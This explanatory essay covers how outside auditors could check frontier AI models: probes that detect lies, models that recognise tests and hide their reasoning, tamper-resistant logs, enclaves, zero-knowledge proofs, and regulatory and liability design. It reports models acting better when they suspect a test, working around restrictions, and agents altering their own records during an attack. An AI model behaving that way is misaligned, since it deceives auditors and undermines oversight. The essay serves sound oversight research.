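An accountant can understand a ledger entry showing that a customer owes $30 million, but an auditor can't interpret a single model weight of 0.0173 on its own, because its effect depends on billions of other weights. The auditor therefore has to learn about the model by running experiments on it, and the value of deeper access depends on how much it improves those experiments.

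Goyal and colleagues measured this in experiments where small neural networks, called probes, acted as auditors. The probes first received only a model's answer, then the probabilities or raw score behind it, and finally the values inside the model's layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. Two of the three tasks were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the lie-detection task, for example, a score of 0.9 means that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply 90 percent of the time.

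| Task | Models audited | Result with the answer alone | Gain from deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Quite accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 0.50 | 0.08 from the raw score, 0.06 from the last layer, almost nothing from the middle layer, 0.05 from the first |
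| Detect a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model | 0.08 to 0.21 |

For the gap between groups, asking more questions usually reduced the error by more, 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe wasn't too small. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers. In the second task, a yes-or-no answer gives no clue about whether it came from a different input, so no number of questions could replace access.

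In detecting lies, nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which improved the score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 100 example replies and that one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 examples and no layers. With 3,000 examples and the one layer, it scored 0.98. A developer worried about secrets could therefore reveal one layer and give the auditor most of what full access would provide. This wouldn't work equally well for every model, since the probe for Mistral, one of the four models, kept improving as it saw more layers.

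These scores are for the type of lie the probes were trained on, in which the model was following an instruction to deceive. On other types, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of these, models gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, and the probes for two models did no better than guessing. Training on more examples usually made the results on new types slightly worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to the original type.

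That is a serious problem because an auditor can't collect examples of a kind of deception nobody has noticed yet. The study also leaves out some of the main uses of white-box access. Its auditors could look at the model's internal values but couldn't change the weights, so the study doesn't show how much an auditor might learn by training a model further to bring out a hidden ability.

Researchers can also interpret a model's internals by finding patterns of activity that tend to appear with a particular concept, such as a city or a programming error. If the output changes when they strengthen or suppress a pattern, they have good evidence that the pattern influences the model's behavior. Another method traces some of the steps that led to a particular answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers who used it on one of the company's models said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter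 of the prompts they tried.

These methods can show that a model contains some piece of information or that an internal pattern contributed to an answer, but they can't yet show that a model lacks a dangerous ability or has no hidden aim. A financial auditor can check that the entries in a ledger add up to the published total. Nobody has an equivalent check for weights, so an auditor who searches a model's internals and finds nothing wrong doesn't know how much the search missed.

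### When the model notices the test

A tablet dissolves at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently when it is inspected. Unannounced inspections don't prevent this, because the test itself contains the clues that the model is being tested.

Even the tester's name can affect a test's results. In *user awareness in frontier models* (August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues describe a Transluce experiment that tried 280 user identities on Anthropic's Claude models. The identities included well-known people in AI, made-up colleagues of those people, celebrities and ordinary Americans. They appeared in details such as an email address and a saved note, and had nothing to do with the tasks.

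Claude's confidence that it would follow through on its stated choices was on average 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI people than with ordinary users. Claude also graded their answers slightly lower. Shifts this small would rarely change an audit's conclusion, but some individuals had a larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. When the key comparison was repeated on 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

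Auditors can hide their identity by using invented names, but disguising the test itself is harder. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 percent of test cases.

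An auditor who has only the test results can't tell whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, or whether it has the same suspicion during ordinary use. If it does have the same suspicion in ordinary use, the results could still be a fair guide. But if the model is more careful whenever it suspects a test, 96 percent of the results may describe its best behavior.

Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check. Zhong and colleagues found that 30 percent of the reasoning from an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned who the user was. For the newest Claude and GPT models, the figure was less than 3 percent, although their behavior still changed with the user. Their reasoning rarely mentioned being tested either, so the absence of such a mention is poor evidence that a model hasn't detected a test. This doesn't contradict the institute's 96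 percent, because the models were different and Zhong and colleagues mostly asked short questions. AISI also found that models are increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

Access to internals can help auditors partly correct for a model's ability to recognize tests. An auditor who finds the internal patterns that go with recognizing a test can suppress them and run the test again. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests. The method depends on finding the right patterns, and suppressing them may disturb the model's other behavior.

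Records are the other remedy, because a model can't change its behavior in a conversation that is already over. Suppose an auditor gives an AI agent 2,000 test tasks and it works around a restriction in 4 of them, or 0.2 percent. The auditor then reads a random sample of 2,000 tasks the agent did for customers and finds that it worked around the restriction in 30, or 1.5 percent. The customers' tasks may have been harder, so the auditor can run the same tasks again as a test. If the rate is still 1.5 percent, the tasks explain the difference. If it drops to 0.2 percent, the agent has probably recognized that it is being tested.

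The auditor can also read training records, which may show that the developer trained the model on tests much like the auditor's or rewarded it for sounding cautious. Internal reports may describe behavior that staff saw in ordinary use but could not reproduce in a test.

Records are a safeguard only if the model couldn't alter them. OpenAI's agents altered some of their records during the attack on Hugging Face, so an auditor should prefer logs from a separate system that the model can't reach. This will become more important as developers hand more work to their own models, which will then write more of the records. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, considers how AI systems may become harder to audit before an incident and to investigate after one.

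### Working on the company's machines

An auditor who wants to examine weights without taking them away has four main options. They differ in how much an outsider still has to take on trust:

| Method | What it can show | Whom an outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Whatever the auditor has the time and tools to test | The company to supply the real model, and the auditor to report honestly |
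| Restricted interface | The results of tests on the model's internals | The company, which runs the tests and returns the results |
| Secure enclave | That a particular program ran on particular files | The chip maker, and whoever has physical control of the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a particular model produced a particular answer | The mathematics and software behind the proof |

On-site work needs the least new technology. It mainly requires staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that AI companies may have few people who have run such arrangements. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are probably the most extensive published example, although the team mainly studied internal data and interviewed employees.

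With a restricted interface, the auditor remotely sends an instruction, such as a request for the values in one layer while the model answers a question, and the company's computers carry it out and return only the result. The company has to build and maintain the interface and decide which results would reveal too much. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project, has let outside researchers run such experiments on a version of Meta's Llama with 405 billion weights. This shows that the method works on large models, but Meta had already published those weights, so the project did not need to keep them secret.

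A dishonest company could connect either kind of auditor to a safer model than the one it sells. This resembles the swapped responses in the study by Goyal and colleagues. They think deeper access makes such deception harder because the company has to fake many layers of internal values instead of a single answer. But a company that runs a complete substitute model doesn't have to fake any values. To catch the substitution, the auditor needs a way to check that the model under test is the one customers use.

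### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is hardware that runs code on data its operator can't read. The developer loads encrypted weights, the auditor loads encrypted test questions, and the chip decrypts both only inside the protected area. The two sides agree in advance on which results may leave the enclave. The chip also signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the program it ran, so each side can check that nobody changed the program.

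An enclave can protect the auditor's unused test questions as well as the developer's weights. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute, using harmless stand-ins for the secret model and questions.

A 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips found that running a language model in protected mode slowed typical queries by less than 7 percent, though the largest model it tested had 70 billion weights. Convenience is a bigger problem than speed. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and they think enclaves probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

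The guarantee also depends on the security of the hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that users have to trust the chip maker's secret keys and its defenses against indirect ways of extracting data. The method also works only on certain chips, not including Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. In October 2025, university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and then forge the signed statements.

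It therefore matters who keeps the machine during an audit, because a developer that keeps it could forge a statement about which model was tested, and an auditor that keeps it might be able to steal the weights. It would be safer to put the machine in a data center that neither controls, or at the developer's offices under the auditor's seal and camera.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. For a language model, the company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to a particular set of weights without disclosing them. The company can then attach a proof to an answer, and anyone can check that the answer came from the model with those weights.

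Until recently, zero-knowledge checking took too much computation to be practical. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put it at thousands of times the computation needed to run the model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve, which has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

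FlashProve's demonstration is the largest so far, on a model with 400.7 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token. *Sable* (2026), a paper on another proof system, gives a proving time of 0.56 trillionths of a second for each weight in use and each token. For a model that uses 20 billion weights at a time, a proof covering 1,000 tokens would take about 11 seconds on one H100 chip. An earlier system, zkLLM, took about 54 times as long per weight and token, though on an older chip.

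FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while commercial systems use rounded decimals, so it doesn't prove exactly what a company runs. Song explains that the two versions can produce different outputs in long texts, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. A company that answered honestly might then be unable to prove it.

Song's own system checks a random sample of the calculations that companies actually run. At its default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. Reducing that allowance to 10 percent would take about 6.6 times as much proving. The system is far from commercial scale. A proof for a model with 600 million weights took 450 seconds, and Song has run only reduced or partial versions on models with up to 30 billion.

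*Sable* reproduces every rounding step exactly, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and a long enough series of them would leak the weights. A company therefore could not publish the proofs for a secret model. An auditor who already has access to the weights could still use the proofs on the company's premises.

Proofs about training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 13 billion weights, compared with 10 million in the 2024 work on proving single training steps. For the largest model, committing to the weights took about half an hour and the proof took another 131 seconds. But the proof covered a sample of only 512 tokens, while developers often train large models on trillions.

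An auditor could use proofs of individual answers to catch a company that sells a different model from the one it submitted for testing. The auditor would examine the submitted model on site and record its fingerprint. Later, the auditor would choose some answers that customers had received and ask the company to prove that this model produced them. The company must not know in advance which answers the auditor will choose. If the company had used another model for 1 percent of its answers, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If proofs cost 80 times as much as the answers, proving one answer in 10,000 would add about 0.8 percent to the company's computing bill.

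This would show that customers got the model the auditor tested, but not that the model was safe. It also might not cover every system around the model. For example, Song's current version leaves out separate models that filter dangerous requests, so a company could switch off its filter after the audit and every proof would still pass. The auditor would have to check the company's logs to find out whether the filter was on.

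## Against what standard would an AI auditor judge the records, and who should do it?

An auditor who confirms that customers received the tested model still needs a standard for deciding whether to pass it. Drug inspection and financial audit both have such standards.

Drug inspectors have two kinds of written standard. Good manufacturing practice rules apply to every drug maker and cover matters such as cleaning, testing and record-keeping. If a company breaks them, the law treats its drug as adulterated even if nothing is wrong with the tablets. The approved application covers one drug, including its ingredients, manufacturing process and test limits. The company writes the application, but the FDA has to approve it. The FDA also has to approve any major change to the manufacturing process before the company sells a drug made that way.

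Financial auditors in the United States use generally accepted accounting principles, which a private board writes and the SEC recognizes. Under these rules, the pump maker must record repair costs that are probable and that it can reasonably estimate. It can argue over whether the figure is 2 or 4 percent of sales, but it can't leave the cost out.

An AI auditor in Illinois would mainly use a standard the developer wrote itself. The Illinois General Assembly's Act requires each large developer's safety framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, such as setting danger thresholds and responding to incidents. The Act doesn't say where the thresholds should be or require anyone to approve them. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

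The generally accepted auditing standards that the Act refers to cover how an auditor gathers and documents evidence. They don't define a safe model, just as they don't define a profit, so an AI auditor would still need a standard to judge the records against.

The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and lets investors judge it. But securities law includes detailed accounting rules. Investors who distrust a company can also refuse to buy its shares, while people harmed by a biological weapon may never have used the AI model that helped someone make it.

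### Passing an audit on a vague promise

NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) criticizes some developers' frameworks for commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". If a developer promised to assess each new model's biological risks "as appropriate" and added that sentence about experts, an auditor would have little to check its records against.

The auditor asks for the records of the latest release, which show that two employees spent an afternoon asking the model 40 questions about viruses and decided that its answers were no worse than a textbook's. They consulted nobody outside the company, which released the model the next day. Because the company did assess the risk and did not have to consult outside experts, the auditor can truthfully report that it "substantially complied", the test in the Act, without learning whether the model could help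 someone make a virus.

Now suppose a rival makes a precise promise. It will give 50 novices a laboratory task with its model's help and 50 others the same task without it. If the model raises the success rate by more than 30 percentage points, the company won't release it. In the trial, 5 of the 50 novices without the model succeed, as do 18 of the 50 with it. The difference is 26 percentage points, so the company releases the model.

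This auditor can check far more, including who took part and whether the company left out any results. But the audit doesn't establish that 30 points was a sensible limit. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be from about 10 to 42 points, and the framework didn't specify how certain the company had to be.

The careful company also runs a greater risk of failing its audit. If it had tested only 45 novices in each group, the auditor might have had to report a deviation, whereas the vague company could hardly break its promise. An audit of compliance alone could therefore encourage developers to promise less. An auditor could reduce this problem by listing the commitments that were too vague to test. NYU Stern suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish guidance on what makes an audit adequate, and that other states set standards for the frameworks themselves.

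### What would count as adequate?

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would provide part of the standard. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares the two kinds of audit to grading an essay, where checking that a student answered the question is quick but judging the argument takes real work.

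The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $40 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, which gives an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, which gives an expected loss of $100 billion. Nobody can reliably tell which of these probabilities is right.

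The FDA also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a drug, but it has trial results from many patients who took the drug and many who didn't. An IVO would have to propose its own measurements and methods when it applied for a license. The Under Secretary would have to find them adequate, but two IVOs could still use different methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

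One of the people who developed the IVO model concedes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that measurement is far from good enough for serious oversight.

### Why an FDA for AI is difficult

Besides inspecting drug companies, the FDA requires them to test new drugs and uses the results to decide whether to approve them for sale. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this "approval regulation" and argue that it depends on conditions that advanced AI may not meet.

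One condition is a clearly defined product. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients all concern the same thing. But a developer or customer can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and it isn't obvious how large a change should require a new approval. An AI model can also be dangerous before release because someone could steal and use it, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf threatens few people.

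The regulator must also be able to measure the risk. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and know how to estimate its likelihood. For AI, some of the worst outcomes have never happened, and testers may not have thought of them. As a warning, Carpenter and Ezell cite the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

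Approval also requires the regulator to know that a company is developing something. Drug trials involve hospitals, ethics committees and registration with the FDA, and insurers and doctors would probably notice a drug that was sold widely. An AI company can train and use a model internally without involving any of these outsiders, though the data center that supplies its computing power might notice a large training run.

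Finally, the regulator must be able to stop unapproved activity. This is harder if small laboratories can build dangerous models or developers can move abroad. A country that approves only safe models is still exposed to an unsafe one built elsewhere.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They point out that the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect drugs already on the market and remove bad ones, but most drugs did not need federal review before sale until the 1930s. Companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until after 1962. Regulators learned from experience and from better medical statistics. This history is an argument for starting with inspection, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe while regulators are still learning could be hard to recover from.

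### The case for approval anyway

In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. He had earlier favored making developers publish their safety procedures, because rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI models posed serious risks to cybersecurity.

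Under Amodei's plan, outsiders would test the most advanced models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

A short list partly answers the objection that nobody can foresee every harm, because the government wouldn't have to, but it doesn't answer the objection about measurement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a rival plan from OpenAI and finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, both of which are also on Amodei's list. An approval system could begin with cyberattack ability, which is easier to test because testers can count the working attacks a model produces.

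OpenAI's plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate models before release. But the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan notes that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the center's capacity to keep up.

Amodei puts the typical time for a drug to get through regulation at seven or eight years, but an AI model may be out of date within months. An approval system for AI would have to decide much faster, and with poorer evidence.

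### Which objections apply to inspection alone?

Inspection without approval avoids much of the measurement problem. An inspector can establish whether a developer ran the tests it reported, and whether anyone deleted the bad results, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The inspector needs that estimate only when judging whether the precautions are good enough, as an IVO would have to.

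The definition of the product also matters less when an inspector examines a whole company, because the inspector can read the records of every version of its models, including one that engineers changed last week. The law still has to define which companies it covers.

The other two objections apply almost in full. An inspector can't ask for the records of a model that nobody outside the company knows about, and can't enter a laboratory in a country that refuses access.

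Without the power to approve products, an AI auditor would also lose the leverage that approval provides. Drug companies make much of their profit from new products, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008 that suggests companies cooperate less when this pressure weakens. Five years after approval, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. An AI developer that never needs approval would need some other reason to cooperate.

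### Government inspectors or private auditors?

| | Government inspectors | Auditors the developer hires | Licensed private bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | FDA | Illinois audit | IVOs in the FRONTIER Act |
| Who chooses them | The government | The developer | The developer, from those with a license |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, often with industry fees | The developer | Presumably the developer |
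| Main advantage | They have no client to lose | They can pay more for scarce experts | They can pay more, and the government can revoke the license |
| Main weakness | Hiring, and political pressure | The client can replace them | The client can replace them, and few clients exist |

The government already has some of what an AI auditor would need. Khan mentions its classified intelligence, its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its secure computers. It lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' own specialists, but she thinks it could acquire all three. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests unreleased models, so a government body can do at least part of the job.

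King prefers private bodies because they could attract former AI engineers and insurance experts, who would compete to do the work well. Former engineers know where to look for problems, but they may own shares in their old employers. King still wants the federal testing center to develop methods that everyone can use, which would make it harder for an IVO to attract clients with an easy test.

Competition among verifiers may not reward thoroughness. King argues, plausibly, that no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive, but a developer has much less reason to want one that finds more problems. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, makes the related point that auditors who do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't.

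The small number of developers makes this worse. A large accounting firm has many clients and can afford to lose one. Khan counts roughly five developers of the most advanced models. If three IVOs shared them, an IVO with two clients could lose half its income by upsetting one of them. Khan therefore suggests that government assessment could be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry.

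Evidence from pollution audits suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had some factories audited by firms assigned at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely than those hired by factories to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one helped. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether an AI company's precautions are adequate.

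Government agencies can become dependent on an industry too. The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional committee found conflicts of interest in this arrangement and concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. Khan sees a similar risk if the federal testing center develops its methods with the companies it evaluates. Amodei worries about political favoritism and wants legal safeguards against it.

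### Should anyone be able to sue the auditor?

The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's "willful misconduct". A business that lost $5 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO even for willful misconduct, because the exception doesn't cover property.

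Injured people would have little chance of winning a lawsuit against the IVO either. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the IVO's files until it had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. The bill's definition of willful misconduct comes from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other products for health emergencies. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose. An IVO that approved a company's precautions after reading ten documents out of a thousand would be careless, but probably not liable.

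Some protection from liability is reasonable because one catastrophe could lead to claims far larger than any IVO could pay or insure against, so qualified organizations might refuse the work. But investors can sue financial auditors for some bad audits, which gives them a reason to be careful even when no regulator is watching. A limit on damages would preserve some of that incentive without making every assessment a threat to the IVO's survival.

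Government inspectors have similar protection, because people generally can't sue the United States over an official's policy judgments. But inspectors don't depend on fees from the company they inspect. The bill would give IVOs much of the government's immunity while leaving them with a commercial reason to please the developer.

The main remaining threat to a careless IVO is the loss of its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out not to have acceptable protection, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems, but it might protect itself by reporting every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to notice. If only two or three IVOs exist, the Under Secretary may hesitate to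 close one. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the number of IVOs, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

### A profession that doesn't exist yet

The Illinois audits are due to start in 2028. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the state requires "a profession that does not exist". Auditors must show that they are competent and have experience with experts in the safety of advanced models, but no board licenses them or disciplines those who do bad work. Both authors helped found an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if the profession they want were created.

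They think neither obvious group of candidates is ready. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules and can hire AI experts, but they have to work out how to use that expertise in an audit. Specialist evaluation groups know how to test models but have less experience of auditing compliance, and many do research with the developers. Malackowski and Malackowski say that Illinois forbids such relationships, but this overstates the Act, which forbids a financial interest between the auditor and the developer without defining one. Unpaid research might be allowed, while a large gift of computing would be harder to defend.

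Auditors' skills are a bigger constraint than their numbers. Assigning a team of 20 to each of five developers would take only 100 people, but they would have to understand both AI and auditing, and the developers could offer many of them better-paid jobs.

Technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the audit requirement as premature because certified auditors, methods and safety standards did not yet exist. NYU Stern replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, that checking compliance is a fairly modest task, and that the law itself will create demand for auditors and standards.

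The history of financial auditing partly supports this reply. In 1933, Congress introduced audit requirements for companies selling shares to the public, before accountants had a comprehensive set of written standards. Their professional body began issuing formal bulletins on accounting principles in 1939. The same year, in response to a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, it told auditors to observe the counting of inventory and to confirm with customers what they owed. McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditors had checked the documents for drugs supposedly held in warehouses, but had never gone to see whether the drugs were there.
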